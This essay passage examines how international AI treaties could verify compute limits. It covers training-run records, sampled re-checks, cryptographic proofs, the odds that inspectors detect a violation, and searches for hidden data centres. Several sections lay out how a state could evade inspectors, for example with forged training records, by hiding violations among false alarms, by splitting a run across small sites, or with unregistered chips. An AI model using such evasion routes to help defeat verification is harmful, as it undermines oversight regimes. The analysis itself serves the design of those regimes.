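To tell whether a run was legal, inspectors need the owner's record of it, because a hash of some weights isn't enough. The record contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights saved along the way). Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would instead pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, redo the training between them and check whether the result nearly matches the later checkpoint. They would do this on a computer cluster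 that both sides trust, so that they learn the result without seeing the owner's secrets.

How well this works depends on how much of the record a cheater has to falsify. If inspectors repeat ten of 1,000 segments, they will probably expose widespread falsification. But if the cheater can connect a harmless beginning to a forbidden model with one false segment, the inspectors will find it only 1 percent of the time. The record may contain just one false segment even when the run occupies thousands of chips from which inspectors could take a snapshot.

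Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing the segments where the weights changed most. Shavit notes that an owner could prove the size of each change without revealing the weights.

The harder problem is a forged record that passes every test. Researchers have fooled an early version of the segment test, which its inventors had designed to prove who owns a model. A treaty needs a stronger test, because the owner knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Baker and colleagues describe one kind of forgery, in which the supposed training code writes in weights that the owner computed earlier. Researchers have proposed rules against this and similar tricks, but nobody has proved that the rules exclude every forgery.

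Shavit leaves a provably secure test to future research but sees some advantages for inspectors. The owner must submit its record without knowing which tests the inspectors will use, and they can keep some methods secret, as the IAEA does. A treaty could also require the owner to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record.

### From chips to cables

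Shavit's design had several unsolved parts, and later work has changed some of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. It suggests inspectors could start with existing chips even if their security is imperfect.

Baker and colleagues extend the method of re-running segments to work other than training. Many AI chips also run programs such as climate models, and Shavit had found no reliable way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. If inspectors can also repeat sampled parts of a physics simulation, the owner has less reason to ask for exemptions, and a cheater has fewer exempt chips on which to hide a training run.

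Cankaya's draft proposes putting the recording devices on the network cables instead of on the chips. New chips take years to develop, and rival governments have no accepted way to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden weakness. Devices on cables are much simpler, and a state could add them to existing data centers.

The change makes training harder to monitor, though. A small group of chips can run a finished model to answer requests, and relatively little data enters or leaves the group. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or record samples from its fastest connections. For runs that span several data centers, Cankaya suggests sampling the links between them at random, so the owner can't predict which link the inspectors will record.

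In the comments on the draft, Cankaya proposes starting with checks on inference, the running of finished models, and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. Researchers at a workshop in May 2026 also saw inference as easier to check than training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current methods can probably prove which model is running, whereas evidence about training is left to future research. Starting with inference makes technical sense, but a treaty that limits training needs checks on training first, because an audit of a finished model comes after the violation and covers only the models that a state presents.

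### What 300 clean checks show

Cankaya's draft includes a general table that applies the compounding formula to n random checks when a share p of all recorded items breaks the rules. An item could be a chip, a segment of training or one answer from a model.

| Items checked, all clean | Violating share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of detecting a 1% share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% share |
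|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The second column is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. "95 percent confidence" means that if the violating share were larger than this figure, a sample would come back clean less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the state is 95 percent likely to be honest, because that likelihood also depends on how tempted the state was to cheat.

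The formula does not include the total number of items, so 300 checks rule out the same share in a small fleet of chips as in a huge one. But the size of the training run matters for a treaty, and a run of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger fleet. The 4,030 chips in the earlier example are 4 percent of 100,000 chips but only 0.04 percent of 10 million. If every chip in the run holds evidence, 300 random checks will almost certainly find it in the smaller fleet but have an 11 percent chance of finding it in the larger one, where inspectors would need about 7,400 checks to reach 95 percent.

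Automatic checks can reach such numbers easily. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day, and assumes that cryptographic proofs confirm a sample of the answers. At the measured speed of one existing system, 100 extra chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If all the sampled answers pass, inspectors can rule out that more than 0.028 percent of answers are violations.

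That still leaves room for nearly 5 million forbidden requests on that day. A single forbidden request would have a 1 in 1.6 million chance of detection. But if the owner disguised a training run as ordinary requests for 90 days, inspectors would make about 990,000 checks over that period. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the run even if it accounted for only 0.0003 percent of requests, less than the work of one chip if all requests are equally demanding.

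Sample size is therefore unlikely to be the weak point of such a system. The assumptions behind the table are more likely to fail. As with sealed records, the owner must commit to every item before the draw, and work on unmonitored chips can't be selected. The sample must also be random, and one commenter worried that the owner could influence what gets drawn, because it decides how to group its work into records.

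The figures in the table also hold only if a check always finds a fault when there is one. If each check independently misses half of all faults, 300 clean checks still rule out a share above 2 percent, instead of 1 percent. But if all the checks miss the same kind of fault, even 3,000 clean results provide no evidence against it.

### Checking the same act again

Stored records offer some protection against a shared blind spot. In Cankaya's design, inspectors can later recheck the same act by running better software on the old record. An owner who can't produce the data, or whose data doesn't match the hash, fails the check.

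This also weakens the advantage of rehearsal. A state can secretly test its method against inspectors' current software, but not against software that doesn't exist yet. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the method defeats every current check, and a 50 percent chance that a tool developed next year will expose it if it does. The chance that the violation is never detected falls from 20 to 10 percent, which no number of extra checks with the old software could achieve. A discovery after the response window would still come too late to take away a decisive advantage.

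Checking inference also requires storing much less data than checking training. A finished model has one fixed set of weights, which inspectors can use to repeat any past request. In training, the weights change at every step, so repeating a step requires the weights from just before it. One copy takes up about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose keeping the copies from the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes and is affordable for a large data center.

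Inspectors who want to check an older step would need a complete archive, or would have to rerun training from an earlier checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, they would rerun about 500 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen step.

### Can inspectors repeat training exactly?

A dispute in the comments on Cankaya's draft was partly about how each step depends on the one before. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If a repeated calculation doesn't match the original exactly, inspectors must either tolerate small differences, which a cheater might exploit, or investigate many that have innocent causes.

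One commenter argued that exact repetition requires every piece of software in a data center to behave predictably, and that a single exception or update could break it. This requirement would burden honest and dishonest work alike and encourage everyone to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replied that inference already normally gives exactly the same results when repeated under fixed conditions. In Cankaya's tests, results varied only when parts of a calculation could finish in different orders. Developers have their own reason to avoid such variation, since it can make training unstable. Inspectors need a few facts about the original calculation, such as the chip type and how many requests it handled together, but they don't need identical hardware.

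The commenter conceded the point for inference but wrote that training steps depend on one another, so "there's no cheap sampled re-check to fall back on". Cankaya agrees that inference and training are very different problems, which is why the draft starts with inference.

The commenter's claim is probably too strong. If the owner has saved the right checkpoint, inspectors can repeat one segment without repeating everything before it, as Shavit proposed. But this works only if the checkpoint is genuine, and verifying that requires checking the previous segment. Small differences between the original run and the repeat also grow with each step, so long segments are harder to compare than short ones. Sampled checks on training are therefore possible in principle, but each takes more work and depends on more of the record.

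### Alarms to hide behind

The same commenter thought a more serious problem was that a cheater could hide its violations among false alarms from the AI inspectors, the programs that would evaluate sampled work in Cankaya's design.

False alarms could greatly increase the number of checks inspectors need. Suppose that 0.1 percent of items break the rules. With no false alarms, 3,000 checks find at least one violation 95 percent of the time. If the AI inspectors also flag 1 percent of honest items, those checks produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones. If nobody can tell them apart, inspectors can only test whether the total number of flags is higher than false alarms alone would explain. To detect the excess 95 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest state, they would need about 115,000 checks.

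Even that assumes they know the false-alarm rate exactly. If the rate for honest work could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 percent, they could mistake an extra 0.1 percent of real violations for ordinary error, however many checks they made.

A reliable second look at each alarm would remove most of this protection. Inspectors would then need only the original 3,000 checks and about 33 investigations. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on an investigation procedure in advance, and that procedure would have to provide the second look. The commenter objected that an investigation can't be better than its evidence, and that the AI inspectors' error rate limits what anyone could prove. The draft lists the AI inspectors' precision and resistance to manipulation as open research questions.

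For a limit on training runs, the problem may be smaller than the exchange suggests. Cankaya distinguishes questions of fact, such as whether a model is on an approved list, from judgements about how it was used. The number of operations in a run is closer to a question of fact. An AI inspector might still have to judge whether some activity was training, and Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI did this from measurements such as power use and temperature. But a suspicious result would lead to repeating a calculation rather than debating intentions. A treaty that also restricted the purposes of training would depend much more on fallible judgement.

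### Measured costs and estimates

Re-running a sample takes roughly as much computation as the original work in that sample. Inspectors could avoid this by checking cryptographic proofs instead. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets an owner prove that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping the inputs secret.

Full proofs are slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion weights. VeriLoRA, from 2026, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, which here means adapting a finished model by training a small addition to it. This is much easier than training the model from the start.

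Sampling inside the calculation is far faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the owner commits to all the intermediate results of one answer. The checker follows a random path from the output back to the input and verifies the arithmetic at each point. Checking isolated random points had worked badly, because a substituted model often differed noticeably only in the late stages. A path always includes those stages and ends at an input the cheater can't change.

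The method takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests with very different models, the checker always detected the substitution, and several attempts to forge the intermediate results failed. Anchuri and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee than a full proof gives, and recommend the method where repeated requests raise the chance of detection or where cheaters face penalties. It covers only inference, so it cannot yet check a training run.

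Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying training with sampled proofs. The owner would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and model design, then add hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. Devices on the network would record independent evidence, because an owner could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. Inspectors could pick a step at any time and ask for a proof that it followed the declared procedure.

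| Check | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof of one pass through a finished model (zkLLM) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one chip |
| Full proof of one fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | about 250 seconds on one chip |
| Sampled check of one answer (Anchuri and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | milliseconds |
| Exactly repeatable training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion weights on eight chips | training 1.6 to 8.2 percent slower |
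| Sampled proofs throughout a large training run (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | none | an estimated 2 to 10 percent of the cost of training |

The last row is a proposal, and the other four are demonstrations. For a $100 million training run, the estimated cost is $2 million to $10 million, mostly for making the training exactly repeatable. The true cost could be higher, because one part of the calculation becomes 23 to 82 percent slower when it has to be repeatable, and a common way of dividing a large model among chips loses most of its communication speed until someone writes better software for it.

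Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of entries deviate, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the deviation with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. That probability applies to a calculation that inspectors have already chosen to examine. If the cheating is confined to one step in 100,000 and inspectors examine 100 steps at random, they have a 0.1 percent chance of picking that step.

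Their proposal partly addresses this for a limit on total computation. Each proof would include a running total of the operations so far, and the owner could not produce a valid proof once the total exceeded the declared maximum. Crossing the limit would then remain detectable in every later proof, and inspectors might notice it before the run ended.

Nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of proof for the central calculation in training, even for a model with only a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call it the riskiest part of their plan and say they would have to redesign the plan if it failed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. The first version would cover only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and developers improve them further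 through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Inspectors would need other checks for a state that gained its advantage in that later stage.

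## Training at undeclared sites

Inspectors who sample declared chips can only find violations on those chips. If a state has 100,000 chips on the inspectors' register and trains a forbidden model on 5,000 others, the chance of detection is zero whether inspectors sample 60 registered chips or 60,000. Checks on Iraq's declared reactor fuel missed its enrichment program for the same reason.

A state that can choose where to cheat will probably choose the place where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator has to get past only one part of a verification system, so the system's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part.

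Suppose inspectors would detect a forbidden run 99 percent of the time at a declared site and 40 percent of the time at a hidden one. By the earlier condition for a single violation, a 99 percent risk deters a state whose prize is up to 99 times its loss from being caught, but a 40 percent risk deters only if the prize is at most two-thirds of that loss. Because the state can use the hidden site, its risk is 40 percent. It would face the average of the two rates, 69.5 percent, only if it chose between the sites at random with equal odds.

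Raising detection at declared sites from 99 to 99.9 percent would not help, because the state's best option would still be to train at a hidden site. Raising detection at hidden sites from 40 to 50 percent would deter the state from violating for any prize up to the size of the loss. Inspectors still need to check declared chips, since otherwise the state could train on them without any risk. But if both routes cost the state the same, a 40 percent chance of detection at declared sites, equal to that at hidden sites, would deter it as well as 99 percent.

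Baker and colleagues note that the hidden route may be more expensive. If the prize is twice the loss from being caught, a run with a 60 percent chance of escape is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4, or 0.8 times the loss, so the state will comply if secrecy costs it more than that. Strict checks at declared sites can therefore deter a state by leaving it only an expensive alternative. They also note that a state might combine the routes, doing some unreported work on declared chips and some at hidden sites, with each part too small to count as a violation. They suggest setting the threshold for each route at half the overall limit.

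### Looking for the building

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding chips that are already outside them. They ask which task fails first as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Their answer is the search for hidden sites. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, however few of them a violation requires. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A hidden data center, however, looks more like an ordinary building the smaller it gets:

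| Computing power, in H100 chips | Power use | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. The figure comes from one analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that one analysis is not enough to establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building.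 If a state conceals its facilities, they write, nobody can rule out hidden sites with the power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

Whether a satellite detection threshold of 10 megawatts is low enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, well above the threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations. Another would ban runs above 10²⁴, and by the same arithmetic a two-year run at that limit would need only about 20 H100s.

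Counting chips gives a rough idea of how much could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, and most of the other chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, so the 15 percent is not a detection rate. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

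That million chips is an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is not very reassuring. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a cluster of that size would have about 250 times the computing power of the 4,030 chips in the earlier example of a year-long run.

If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But that is also when a state has the best opportunity to hide some. In 1958, one of Melman's evasion teams reached the same conclusion about existing weapons.

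### Which methods fail together

Proposals for AI treaties mostly avoid relying on finding undeclared data centers. Because a determined state could evade satellite imaging and inspections of suspicious sites, Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements to their six layers of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of data centers. A state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. But the chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which are much easier to watch.

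The combined methods for finding a hidden site are therefore quite varied, but several of them share weaknesses:

| Method | How it could reveal a hidden site | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Registered chips go missing | Chips that nobody registered |
| Locks built into chips or servers | Chips stop working without approval | Older chips without locks, or a flaw in the lock |
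| Whistleblower programs | Someone involved reports the site | A small and loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | A small and loyal staff, or refusal |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, unusual purchases | Strict secrecy |
| Satellites and power records | Cooling equipment or a large, constant load | Small sites, disguise, private generators |
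| Inspections on request | Inspectors see the chips | No lead to follow, or refusal |

A stock of unregistered older chips would defeat both tracking and locks. If everyone involved were loyal or afraid, whistleblower programs and interviews would both fail, and informants would be harder to recruit. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, but a future project might need far fewer.

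When inspectors choose sites from satellite images or tips, inspections on request are mainly useful for confirming a suspicion. They add little to the chance of detection, because inspectors never visit the sites that those sources missed.

A government can also block several detection methods at once by withdrawing its cooperation, as Iran did. Inspectors would lose access to staff, power records and suspicious buildings, but satellites and foreign intelligence services would keep working. Other states would treat the refusal as a warning, though they wouldn't learn from it where the chips were.

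Detection methods from different groups are less likely to fail for the same reason. Using unregistered chips doesn't make staff more loyal, for example, and loyal staff can't hide a cooling tower. But suppose six methods, each with a 50 percent chance of detecting the site, came in three pairs, and the methods in each pair always failed together. Their combined chance of detection would be 87.5 percent, instead of the earlier 98.4 percent. The largest gain from an undetected violation that would still leave the state deterred would fall from 63 times its loss if caught to seven times.

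Even this may be too optimistic, because a smaller operation needs fewer chips, fewer people and less power, which makes it harder to find by every method. Some cases are therefore hard for all the methods at once, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates several of these methods separately against private violators and against states:

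| Method | Against private violators | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that verifies locations | High | Medium |
| Inspections on request | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives none of the methods a high rating against a state, though the ratings are judgements and not measurements. A whistleblower program run by one country has trouble reaching people who work on another government's secret project. Rahman argues that the methods need to be combined and that together they would make secret training detectable again.

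### How long the run takes

The longer a secret training run lasts, the more time investigators have to discover it. If they have a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month, their cumulative chance is 21 percent over four and a half months and 71 percent over two years.

These two periods are Rahman's estimates of the longest run worth starting, now and under a strict treaty. The idea is that a very slow run is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. If g is the combined yearly growth rate of all three, the longest sensible run is 1/g years. That is about 4.5 months at recent growth rates, and it would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and a state that fears discovery might choose a much shorter run.

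But finishing sooner requires more chips. Suppose a run uses S sites of equal size for T months, and investigators find each site at an average rate of h per month, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − e^(−hST)

Finishing a run of a given size in half the time requires twice as many sites, so the number of sites multiplied by the duration (S × T) stays the same, and so does the chance of discovery. A state lowers that chance by finishing faster only if it can add chips without making its operation correspondingly easier to find. It also has to build and equip the sites before the run starts, which creates further opportunities for discovery however short the run is.

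Lower computing needs, by contrast, reduce S × T directly. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take a third of the computation after one year and a ninth after two. If a secret run has a 95 percent chance of discovery today and sites stay the same size, that chance would fall to 63 percent after one year and 28 percent after two. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, as Rahman assumes, the chance would fall to 86 percent and then 74 percent. Slowing research on training methods would therefore help considerably to keep inspections useful.

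### Many small sites

A state can also divide a training run among many sites. MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that watching only large data centers encourages cheaters to do this. Each site is then harder to recognize, but investigators have more sites to find, and finding one may lead them to the others.

Parshall calculates how these effects balance in the United States. A draft treaty from MIRI would let owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without registering them. A cluster of that size draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. It would stand out on its own electricity meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. It might not stand out if it shared a large customer's meter, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random.

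Parshall counts about 235,000 sites that could hide a cluster of this size. The formula the IAEA uses for containers of nuclear material gives the number of visits needed, with buildings in place of containers. If 131 of the sites hold a cluster, inspectors need 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)), or about 5,300 visits, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Over two years, that is about 2,650 visits a year.

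| Operations in the run | Sites with 16 chips each | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 chips each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

*Random inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years.*

For a run of 10²⁶ operations, splitting the work among 131 small sites makes the inspectors' task eight times as large. Reducing the run to 10²⁵ operations multiplies the task by nine again. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a big national inspectorate could manage even the largest number in the table.

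It is much less clear that the figures would hold against a foreign government. Parshall trusts the power companies' records, leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and assumes in the main results that a visit always finds any cluster present. If inspectors missed half of the clusters they visited, they would need twice as many visits to find one of the 131 small sites. If there were a single large site, visiting every possible host once would give them only a 50 percent chance of finding it.

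Discovery may also come too late. The 95 percent chance of discovery applies to the full two years, about as long as the training run might take. After one year the chance is about 77 percent, and the time to respond may run out before the second year ends.

The number of sites is also uncertain. Parshall assumes fast connections between sites, while Rahman assumes slower ones and finds that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need several thousand sites of this size. If 4,700 such sites were among the same 235,000 hosts, inspectors would need only about 75 visits a year.

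### Would anyone find it?

Optimists think a large secret training run leaves so many traces that some method will probably reveal it. Electricity companies have already found hidden loads about the size of those a secret run would create. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the province's power company, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

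This shows that a cooperative utility can find many small sites. But the growers stole their power, which left a gap between supply and billing, and a data center that paid for its electricity would leave no such gap. Some of the theft also continued, and a treaty may fail if a single secret operation survives.

Spending can also reveal undeclared training. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a dispersed run of 10²⁶ operations, with every site below the proposed registration limit, would cost about $3.8 billion. A private company could hardly hide a purchase of that size. A major government might afford it and hide it in a military budget, or use chips it already owned.

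*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* warns that if dispersed training keeps improving, the physical signs of the largest training runs could disappear within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

So far, dispersed training experiments have been much smaller than the runs that worry the sceptics. The largest published example Rahman found, the model Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about half of the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴, and about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman's modelling suggests that dispersed runs could exceed every existing or proposed limit. But its main efficiency estimates come from experiments that trained at most 16 copies of a model at once, and Rahman considers the results above 10²⁶ operations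 very uncertain.

Neither side has a measured detection rate for a state hiding a training run, so no real figure can replace the 40 percent in the opening example. The optimists have the stronger case when a run is large, most of its chips have been registered since they left the factory, and other governments can check the power records, while the sceptics have it when a state kept back older chips, controls its own power companies and needs only a small run. As training becomes more efficient, more violations will fit the sceptics' description. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given AI capability out of reach forever. They see verification's purpose as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.
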